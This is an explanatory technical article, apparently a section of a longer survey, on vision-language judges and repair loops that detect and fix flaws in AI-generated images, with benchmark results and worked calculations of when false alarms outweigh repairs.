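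The training data, GenBlemish-27K, has 6,025 images from more than 20 generators, with 27,507 marked flaws. Hands account for 47% of the flaws and faces for 16%. Annotators marked the centre of each flaw, and the flaw's region is a circle around that point with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. In an image 1,008 pixels high, the circle is about 100 pixels across, which would cover a small hand but not an extra leg.

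The table shows plausibility scores on this collection, where the unedited images scored 44.2.

| Editor | On its own | In Agentic Retoucher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-Edit | 44.4 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.4 | 46.8 |
| FLUX-fill | 44.1 | 46.2 |
| SD-inpainting | 45.2 | 46.7 |

Most of the editors achieved almost nothing without a diagnosis, so finding and describing the flaws accounts for most of the gain. The scores come from RichHF, a model that predicts human ratings. RichHF also inspired the design of the distortion map, so the two may overlook some of the same flaws.

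Human ratings provide better evidence. Five people compared images before and after repair without knowing which was which. They preferred the repaired version in 83.2% of cases and the original in 6.6%. For a baseline method, the figures were 27.0% and 12.2%. But the images in GenBlemish-27K average 4.6 flaws each, so these results provide little evidence about how the loop affects images without flaws.

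Shen and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately. The map's correlation with the annotators' marks was 0.56, compared with 0.17 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.51 for InternVL3.5-8B, both general VLMs. Removing the map's extra attention module and one of its training objectives lowered the correlation by only 0.005.

Labelled examples mattered much more for naming defects, where they raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 57.8% to 78.3%. GRPO then raised it to 80.1%. GRPO alone reached only 59.0%, and GPT-5 without training reached 61.3%. The study does not compare final images made with only the map to those made with only the descriptions, so it is unclear which helps the editor more.

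### Rewriting the instruction

*EditThinker* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, December 2025) keeps the editor fixed and rewrites its instructions. The editor first attempts the user's request on a source picture. EditThinker's 8-billion-parameter VLM compares the result with the source, writes an analysis and gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for following the request while leaving everything else alone and one for visual quality. The VLM then writes a better instruction, such as "change the car color to blue while preserving its shape".

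The editor applies each new instruction to the source picture, not to the previous attempt, so damage from failed edits doesn't build up. The loop ends after five edits, or earlier if

√(request score × quality score) ≥ 8

Scores of 7 and 8 give about 7.5, so the loop continues. But scores of 10 and 6.4 give exactly 8, which is enough to end the loop, so an edit that follows the request perfectly can pass despite visible artifacts.

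To make the training data, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 guide editors through 140,000 requests. They kept the 70,000 sequences in which a later edit scored at least as well as the first, and cut each one off at its best edit. They trained EditThinker to imitate 140,000 steps from these sequences, then trained it with GRPO on another 27,000. The GRPO reward weighted the improvement in GPT-4.1's score from one edit to the next at 0.4, matching GPT-4.1's scores at 0.1 and the format at 0.5.

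The next table shows results for the editor FLUX.1-Kontext on GEdit-Bench, which scores edits out of 10. For comparison, the last column shows results when another judge, EditScore-8B, picks the best of the same maximum number of edits.

| Maximum edits | EditThinker | Average edits used | Best-of-N selection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.18 | 1.00 | 6.18 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 1.67 | 6.41 |
| 4 | 7.05 | 2.07 | 6.59 |
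| 6 | 7.06 | 2.24 | 6.62 |
| 8 | 7.14 | 2.35 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 7.16 | 2.44 | 6.67 |

Allowing a second edit adds 0.75 points, most of the 0.98 gained by allowing up to ten. With a limit of two, requests average 1.67 edits, so about a third stop after the first. The standard limit of five scored 7.02, slightly lower than a limit of four, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

Much of the gain is possible without looking at any results. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the request once before the editor started, the score rose by 0.64 points to 6.82, compared with a gain of 0.84 points from the five-edit loop. However, GPT-4.1 is probably a much larger model than EditThinker, and a 32-billion-parameter model built to rewrite prompts reached only 6.53.

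The loop also improves instruction following more than visual quality. Overall scores rose for all four editors tested, but visual quality changed by no more than 0.02 points for three of them. It improved clearly only for OmniGen2, the weakest editor, from 7.04 to 7.44. These benchmarks consist of ordinary editing requests, so they don't test whether EditThinker can repair a malformed hand.

Learning to score accurately helped EditThinker decide when to stop. With a reward for improving edits but none for accurate scores, it reached 6.95 and averaged 3.93 edits. With both rewards, it reached 7.02 and averaged 2.19 edits. Using one model to criticize and another to rewrite lowered the score to 6.90, and omitting the written analysis lowered it to 6.91.

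### Editing the picture or starting again

Some pictures are easier to replace than to repair. In one example from *Generation Navigator* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the prompt specified three benches but the picture had two. An instruction to add a bench didn't help, but a new picture had all three.

Liu and colleagues compared editing the image with starting again at each turn on difficult prompts. Starting again won 47% of the time, editing won 39%, and the rest were ties. They therefore trained a VLM, the navigator, to choose between stopping, editing and starting again, with a limit of three images. A separate VLM reviews and scores each image, and the system returns the one with the highest score, even if it isn't the last.

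The navigator's training reward is the best image's score, plus a quarter of the last image's score, plus a reward for correct formatting, minus a small penalty for extra turns. If three successive images score 3.0, 4.5 and 4.0 out of 5, the total without the formatting reward is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.025, or about 1.08. Stopping after the second image would have given about 1.11, so the navigator learns to stop once it has a good picture.

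On T2I-ReasonBench, which tests prompts that require reasoning, the results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One image, original prompt | 57.8% |
| Best of three, original prompt | 59.3% |
| One image, rewritten prompt | 68.9% |
| Best of three, rewritten prompt | 69.4% |
| Generation Navigator | 79.1% |

About half of the gain comes from rewriting the prompt again and the rest from reacting to the images, since making three images adds little by itself.

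On GenEval's simple prompts, the loop lowered scores until the navigator was trained to intervene less. An untrained navigator scored 0.831 and one trained only on examples scored 0.826, both below the generator's single attempt. Returning the highest-scoring image could not prevent this, because the navigator rewrites the prompt before the first image is generated, so an image from the original prompt is never a candidate. The fully trained navigator scored 0.884 and used fewer turns, averaging 1.67 instead of 1.95.

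The loop is slow. In a timing test on T2I-ReasonBench, it took 52.5 seconds per prompt and reached 77.4%. A version without written reasoning took 21.7 seconds and reached 76.0%.

### When repairs outnumber the damage

A judge-and-repair loop can make a collection worse, because every false alarm sends a sound picture to the editor, which may damage it. Zhang and colleagues created defects for SalArt-VQA by repainting body parts with prompts that did not ask for errors, which shows that editing can introduce flaws unintentionally. They tried up to five times per picture and kept only the defective results, so the benchmark doesn't show how often such damage occurs.

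Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are flawed, and 60% of attempted repairs succeed. A sensitive judge with 90% recall that also flags half of the sound images would send 270 flawed images and 350 sound ones to the editor, which would repair 162 of the flawed ones. A cautious judge with 20% recall and no false alarms would send only 60 images, all flawed, and the editor would repair 36.

| Judge | Sound images spoiled when edited | Repaired | Spoiled | Flawed afterwards |
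|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 10% | 162 | 35 | 173 |
| Sensitive | 50% | 162 | 175 | 313 |
| Cautious | any share | 36 | 0 | 264 |

Let p be the share of images that are flawed, r the judge's recall, f its false-alarm rate, s the share of repairs that succeed and d the share of edited sound images that the editor spoils. One pass reduces the number of flawed images if

p × r × s > (1 − p) × f × d

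With the sensitive judge, the editor spoils as many images as it repairs when it spoils 162 of the 350 sound images, or about 46%. Once the editor spoils more than 36%, the cautious judge leaves fewer flawed images than the sensitive one.

In terms of the judge's precision, the same rule is

precision > d / (s + d)

If the editor repairs 60% of the real flaws the judge flags and spoils 10% of the false alarms, the judge needs a precision above 14% for repairs to outnumber spoiled edits. If the editor spoils 50% of the false alarms, the judge needs a precision above 45%, and the sensitive judge has only 44%.

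Because precision falls when flaws are rare, the sensitive judge with 10% spoilage helps only if more than about 8.5% of the images are flawed. Some of the leading generators that Sheng and colleagues tested produce flawed images less often than that. When one image in ten is flawed, Burgess and colleagues' system of separate checkers has an estimated precision of 14% and would roughly break even.

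Checking again can improve the result because the judge catches some of the images the editor has spoiled. The next table continues the example for the sensitive judge. Images it approves leave the loop, and its errors in each round are independent.

| Sound images spoiled when edited | Start | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 300 | 173 | 120 | 94 |
| 50% | 300 | 313 | 244 | 203 |

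Real repair loops will usually do worse than calculated, because a judge that wrongly flags a hand once will probably flag it again, and repeated edits can degrade the whole picture. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally bad, although a ruined face is worse than a slightly bent finger.

A developer can estimate s and d by running the editor on flagged images and having people compare the results with the originals. With 100 sound images, an observed spoilage rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

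### Wrong places and unwanted changes

A judge can describe a flaw correctly but give the editor the wrong location, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's location errors on SalArt-VQA suggest. For example, the editor might repaint the wrong hand and leave the six-fingered one unchanged. To catch this, the judge should compare the same region before and after the edit, then check the rest of the image for changes.

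*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses separate checklists for these two questions, one for requested changes that may be missing and one for changes nobody asked for. For the barista, the first would cover whether the hand still has six fingers, and the second whether the face or the writing on the chalkboard has changed.

An image editor can alter a picture even when told to change nothing. In examples from *ACEdit* (2026), FLUX.2 Klein was asked several times to "keep the image as is", but the image's colours shifted and details disappeared. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows a chef who looks like a different person after ten edits by a model trained without the paper's safeguard for identity.

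Comparing each picture only with the one before it can miss such drift. *Agent Banana* (2026) found that supposedly untouched regions gradually took on textures typical of the generator, although every edit looked realistic. The judge should always compare the result with the original.

If the flaw is confined to one region, a program can prevent drift by copying all the other pixels back from the original, as *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) suggests. The judge then has to check the border for seams. Copying doesn't work when a repair has to change a shadow or reflection elsewhere.

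### Loops that continue too long

Zhao and colleagues tested using each edited image as the input to the next edit. Their judges guided two editors through up to five edits on 964 images, and the loop returned the last picture. For both editors, all six measures of visual quality were lower than after a single edit.

With Qwen-Image-Edit, the loop's images still scored higher than the originals on five of the six measures, but with Step1X-Edit they scored lower on five. In one example, Qwen-Image-Edit changed the characters' hands in its first two edits without much damage, but coloured speckles appeared in the third and spread in the next two.

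Starting each attempt from the original avoids this build-up. EditThinker and *Med-Banana* (2025), a system for editing medical images, both do this. But the instructions can still drift. *Med-Banana* found that too many rounds could lead away from the requested change. In one EditThinker example, later attempts at a new background removed a phone booth that should have stayed. Another sequence still had the wrong Chinese text after 16 rounds.

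A loop can also replace one defect with another. In a Generation Navigator example, an edit moved a floating frisbee to the ground, but the reviewer then found that the motorcycle beside it had three mirrors and garbled lettering. The system started again. The new picture still had garbled lettering, but it scored 4.79 out of 5 and the loop stopped.

A limit of two or three rounds prevents endless exchanges and, judging by EditThinker's results, keeps most of the benefit. The system should also save every version, including the original. *BluePixel* (2026) limits its retries and chooses the final image by checking all the candidates against the full request.

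Undoing bad edits can help more than making better edits. Suppose the sensitive judge is used with the editor that spoils half of the sound images, and each edited image is then compared with the original. If this comparison rejects 80% of the spoiled versions and 10% of the successful repairs, one round would leave 189 flawed images instead of 313.

### A judge that approves its own repair

If the judge that requested an edit also decides whether it worked, its blind spots affect both decisions. An edit may replace a flaw the judge can detect with one it can't, and the judge may then approve the picture. In *FolioWeaver* (2026), a request to stop triggers a separate completion check instead of ending the process directly. Such a check adds little protection if the same model performs it in the same way.

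EditThinker's measured improvement depends on which model judges the final edits. It was trained with rewards from GPT-4.1, and its main results also come from a GPT judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the edits instead, the gain fell from 0.84 to 0.66 points on GEdit-Bench and from 0.71 to 0.37 on ImgEdit-Bench. The edits still improved, but by less than the original scores suggested.

The final judge should therefore come from a different model family and should not see the first judge's explanation, which could bias it towards deciding that the flaw is gone. It also needs the original picture, or it may approve a well-drawn hand on the wrong person. Different models can still miss the same flaws, so people should inspect a sample of the approved repairs. Xu and colleagues used human judgement earlier in the process, when experts selected successful repairs. *GenShield* learned from these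 repairs when to report that no artifacts remained and stop.

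## Flaws that remain after zooming and tool calls

A repair loop can fix only the flaws its judge reports, and even a judge that zooms in or calls other programs misses some. A close-up helps most when a flaw is in one place and looks wrong on its own. The remaining flaws fall into five groups, according to why a close-up may not be enough to catch them.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Why a close-up can fail | Main evidence |
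|---|---|---|---|
| Distant parts conflict | One shadow points the wrong way | Each part looks normal alone | Models do badly on whole images, but redrawing the shadow helps |
| Something is missing | A dog has three legs | There is nothing odd to enlarge | Models overlook removed parts more often than added ones |
| Expectation overrules the image | A dog has five legs | The model answers "four" anyway | Errors persist even with correct crops |
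| No standard tool measures the flaw | A cup hovers above a table | A detector finds a cup and a table | Trained detectors struggle with errors made in a new way |
| People disagree | A finger looks slightly bent | More detail doesn't settle what counts as a flaw | Raters differ on some defects |

Only the expectation errors clearly remain even with correct close-ups. Most tests of the other groups gave the models no tools, so low scores on those tests don't show that tools would fail.

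### Shadows that point the wrong way

In an image of a café in evening sun, the chairs' shadows might fall to the right while one table's shadow falls to the left. A crop of the table alone would look normal, because the error is visible only when the table is compared with the chairs.

In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) built ShadowBench, a benchmark for this problem. They used photographs of the same place with and without an object to separate the object and its shadow from the background. For each of 458 scenes, they made one version with the correct shadow, one without a shadow, and one with the object and shadow mirrored but the background unchanged. They tested 19 open models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on whole images.

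| Task | Chance | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Read whether a visible shadow points left or right | 50.0% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| Work out the direction of a missing shadow | 33.3% | 46.4% | 50.8% | 85.7% |
| Decide whether one shadow fits the scene | 50.0% | 52.7% | 52.4% | 92.6% |
| Pick the correct shadow from two images | 50.0% | 54.1% | 63.0% | 90.9% |

The models can read a shadow's direction but rarely use the rest of the scene to judge it. On single images, their answers depended mostly on how readily they said "yes". The shares that Morita and colleagues report imply that Gemini flagged about 79% of the wrong shadows but also 75% of the correct ones. GPT-5 flagged about 11% of the wrong shadows and 5% of the correct ones.

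Placing the two versions side by side helped Gemini somewhat. It picked the correct image in both orders for 45.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5 did so for only 17%, because it usually chose the same side in both orders. Written reasoning didn't help the open models, even when the prompt told them to look at neighbouring shadows, the sky and the lighting.

This test compares two whole pictures rather than two regions of one picture. Within one picture, a judge could crop the table's shadow and a chair's shadow, read each direction separately and let a program compare them. If it read each direction correctly 92.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read both correctly about 85% of the time. However, this method would catch only large shadow errors, and it requires a second shadow whose direction is correct.

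### Testing the geometry

A program can compare shadows more exactly. A light, the top of a post and the tip of the post's shadow lie on one straight line in the scene, and therefore also in the picture. If a single small light casts all the shadows, the lines from each post's top to the tip of its shadow must meet at the same point when extended.

Suppose three posts have these positions, in pixels from the left edge and the bottom of the picture:

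| Post | Top | Shadow tip | Where the line reaches a height of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | 400, 400 | 350, 100 | 500 |
| B | 600, 400 | 650, 100 | 500 |
| C | 900, 400 | 700, 100 | 1,300 |

The lines for A and B meet at (500, 1,000), which would be the position of the light. The line for C passes 800 pixels to the right of that point, so C's shadow is wrong if the other two are correct. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so the test needs at least three.

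The same reasoning applies to perspective and mirrors. In a picture, the parallel edges of a building must either meet at a shared vanishing point or stay parallel. The lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are also parallel in the scene, so they follow the same rule.

The arithmetic is easy, but the judge first has to match each point with its shadow or reflection. A soft shadow has no sharp tip, several lamps cast several shadows, and the reflection rule doesn't hold for curved mirrors. A misplaced point could cause a false alarm. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* that researchers already use physical cues to detect manipulated photographs. Their experiments test trained VLMs, so the results don't show how much a geometric program would help a judge.

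### Redrawing the shadow

Morita and colleagues found a remedy that needs no geometry, because image editors turned out to place shadows better than VLMs judge them. It works as follows:

1. The VLM receives the scene without the object's shadow and writes an instruction to add one, without giving a direction.
2. An image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, draws the shadow.
3. The VLM compares the new shadow with the two candidate images and picks the one that matches.

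This raised the open models' average accuracy on the side-by-side test from 51.4% to 73.5%. Gemma-4-31B rose from 50.3% to 89.6%, close to the human score of 90.9%.

The gain seems to come from the editor. In a related test, the VLMs had to infer the direction of a missing shadow from the one the editor had drawn. They were right 65.0% of the time when the editor chose the direction, 67.9% when the researchers supplied the correct one and 30.7% when the direction was random. Human annotators judged the editor's shadow direction correct in 85.9% of scenes.

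The editor also corrected 83.2% of the wrong shadows, so a repair loop might fix a shadow even though its judge can't detect whether the repair worked. The loop would still need a way to select which shadows to edit, since the editor could spoil correct ones.

The first step is easier in ShadowBench than it would be for a generated image, because Morita and colleagues had a clean photograph of the background. A developer would have to erase the suspicious shadow and might leave traces of it. The developer should also avoid editing with the generator that made the picture, because it could repeat the same mistake. Each check requires at least one image edit, which may be too slow for a training reward.

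### Reflections and limbs

To check a reflection, the judge has to find the object and its mirror image, then allow for the viewing angle. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, prompts a VLM to check reflections in two stages. The VLM first decides whether the reflection moves correctly throughout the video, then scores individual frames against the first one. If the mirror or water is no longer in view, the VLM has to answer "not applicable" instead of giving a zero. A judge of still images needs the same option, because a mirror turned away from a person should not show that person.

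SalArt-VQA gives only a rough idea of how well models find bad reflections, because it groups them with impossible physics and garbled text.

Crowded groups of people pose a similar problem. Suppose a hand rests on a woman's shoulder, and the arm behind it leads to nobody. A tight crop shows a well-formed hand. The judge has to follow the arm to a body and check whether that person already has two other arms. SalArt-VQA groups such cases with other errors where parts merge or separate, so its scores don't measure how often models assign a limb to the wrong person. A wider crop could help if it includes everyone nearby, but it would leave fewer tokens for the hand.

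### Missing parts

A judge that zooms in on suspicious regions can easily overlook a missing part, because the spot where it belongs may look normal. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 16 models with 554 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair has the usual number of parts, such as a cat with one tail, and the other has an unusual number. The models gave the usual number in 64 to 67% of their answers when the researchers had removed parts, but in only 22 to 36% when the researchers had added them.

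The models can detect when some things are missing. On ShadowBench, the open models picked an image with a shadow over the same image without one 80% of the time on average, although they could hardly tell a correct shadow from a wrong one. But comparing two images this way is easier than judging a single image, because the model can pick the one that looks more complete.

One way to catch a missing part is to look where it should be. In their benchmark, Esfahani and colleagues draw a box where a missing shadow or reflection belongs. A judge could first list the parts it expects, then crop each location and ask a narrow question such as "is there a shadow under this chair?" The list has to allow for parts that are hidden from view, or the judge will report a hand in a pocket as missing.

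### When expectation overrules the close-up

Even a correctly placed crop doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary images with altered ones, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. They gave the models boxes, outlines, crops or enlarged panels that marked the relevant part. The researchers checked the regions in the everyday images by hand and took those in medical scans from expert labels, so badly placed crops can't explain the remaining errors.

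Without this help, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts made the test harder by reminding the models of what is usually true. Crops and enlarged panels improved both models' accuracy, but their average effect on several open models was weak or negative. Showing the original and altered images together helped in some cases but did not reliably prevent the errors.

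Vo and colleagues examine what different tools can do with altered pictures, including animals with an extra leg and logos with an extra stripe or circle. The table also includes scores for people who saw an animal for two seconds.

| Model or group | Animal legs | Logos |
|---|---:|---:|
| o4-mini, no tools | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| o4-mini, tools available | 3.3% | 15.6% |
| o4-mini, only questions where it used tools | 8.3% | 68.8% |
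| GPT-5, no tools | 4.8% | 15.0% |
| Moondream-2B, marks each item | 74.4% | 16.9% |
| Molmo-72B, only questions where it marked items | 90.1% | 9.5% |
| People | 93.8% | – |

For logos, o4-mini's main problem was that it used its tools on only 11% of the questions, or about 15. It got most of those right, though it chose when to use the tools and may have picked easier questions. For animals, it used tools on about 72 questions and got only six right, so it usually missed the extra leg even after zooming and cropping.

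Marking each leg worked much better. Moondream-2B's counting mode returns a point for every item it finds, and a program counts the points. With only 2 billion parameters, the model answered 74.4% of the leg questions correctly. Telling ordinary models to locate each leg before counting raised their average accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%, so the benefit seems to require a model that has learned to mark items. Marking didn't help with logos, perhaps because their overlapping circles and joined stripes are harder to separate. An image judge could use such a model to mark every fingertip on a generated hand, then count the marks.

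Without tools, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. When o4-mini had tools, its accuracy kept rising with the time it spent. Harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning, so these patterns don't show how making a model think for longer would affect its accuracy.

When Vo and colleagues showed five models a normal animal next to the same animal with an extra leg and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time. A judge comparing an edited hand with the original in a repair loop may therefore fail unless it first counts the fingers in each picture separately.

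Newer models still make these errors. On Alzahrani and colleagues' altered images, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 47.5% of the time, compared with 96.9% on ordinary ones. Both it and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on the altered images than Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, which scored 64.6%. People scored 97.5%. The researchers ran these tests without tools and with reasoning switched off.

Three simple remedies each removed only a small part of the gap between models and people. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images might be altered. Switching on reasoning in four open models added 3.8 points.

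The blurring result complicates the common advice to show the judge a crop and the whole image together. The judge needs the whole image to check shadows, but seeing it can also lead the judge to report the number of legs a dog should have instead of the number shown. ArtifactLens always supplied both, so its results don't show whether the whole image helped. A developer could record the judge's count from the crop alone before showing it the whole image to check how the part fits the scene.

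### Contact, materials and impossible physics

Some flaws are hard to measure because no standard program returns the relevant fact. An object detector finds a cup and a table but doesn't report that the cup is hovering a centimetre above the surface. A depth estimator can show that two objects are at similar distances from the camera, but not that they touch. Neither program tests whether a metal spoon reflects light like plastic. SpatialCritic's tools helped a small judge check which object hides another, but a requested overlap is easier to define than an impossible one.

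In tests by Khan and colleagues, judges without tools were especially poor at detecting physical implausibility. Using a different correct image as the reference, instead of the exact original, may help. With this change, the share of all errors missed fell from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. The comparison covers only harmful edits, so it doesn't rule out that the judges also became more likely to mark down sound images. Developers also often have no image that is known to be correct.

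*How does My Model Fail?* (2025) uses automatic error counts to compare the physical plausibility of images from eight generators, with means ranging from 38.0 for FLUX to 74.2 for SDXL-Turbo. These counts can rank generators but don't identify which images are flawed.

The obvious alternative is to train a detector on examples. Esfahani and colleagues rendered 500 scenes and made ten flawed versions of each, with errors in shadows, reflections, contact, highlights or depth order. They trained three VLMs to detect the error, name it and draw a box around it. The table shows results for one, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, and the last is the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes as a percentage of the total area they cover.

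| Test images | Flawed or sound | Type of error | Box overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New scenes | 94.8% | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| New objects, materials and lighting | 86.7% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| Same errors made in a new way | 77.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| People, new scenes | 96.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The drop was largest when the researchers changed how they made the errors. For example, they can create a wrong shadow by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering. Both methods produce the same physical error but leave different traces in the pixels, and the detector had evidently learned some of those traces along with the physics. An image generator makes its errors in yet another way, so a developer should expect a further drop unless the training set includes that generator's images.

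Results on edited pictures support this concern. A model trained only on the renderings correctly answered 38.6% of the questions in PICABench, a test of physical realism in image editing. Adding 20,000 examples of edited images to the training data raised this to 49.1%.

Detectors trained on artifacts in real generator output also often fail to locate flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on SalArt-VQA by checking which of four boxes best matched the region each detector had marked. LEGION did best but picked the correct box for fewer than half of the flawed images. PAL4VST and SIDA-7B were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct box at least 54% of the time, even though it could also answer "none of these". The detectors had no way to reject all four boxes in this test, so they could not correctly pass an image without flaws.

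A trained detector may still help by suggesting where to look, if another model or a person checks the region. ArtifactLens's results suggest that object shape will probably remain difficult.

### Flaws people disagree about

The benchmarks with the clearest results leave out most disputed flaws. Zhang and colleagues kept only defects that reviewers agreed on, and Alzahrani and colleagues regenerated images whose parts were hard to count. Near-perfect human scores on these tests therefore don't mean that people would agree on whether every odd finger or strange fabric is a flaw.

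People can also agree that an image is flawed without agreeing on the flaw. Esfahani and colleagues' three raters scored 96% when deciding whether an image was flawed but 82% when naming the error. Some of the error categories are similar, such as a floating object and an impossible overlap. A judge that confuses two similar categories may still be good enough for filtering images, but it could give an editor the wrong instruction.

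Some disagreement between raters comes from how long they look. In Vo and colleagues' study, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time after 0.2 seconds and 94% of the time after two seconds. A developer who gets conflicting labels should first show the raters an enlarged crop and give them more time. If they then agree, the flaw was hard to see, and zooming may also help the judge.

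If raters still disagree, the dispute is probably about what counts as a flaw. A bent finger may be acceptable in a cartoon but not in an advertisement for gloves. The developer then has to set a rule for the intended use or train the judge to predict what share of people would object. If six of ten raters object to a hand, a score of 0.6 describes their opinion better than the label "flawed".
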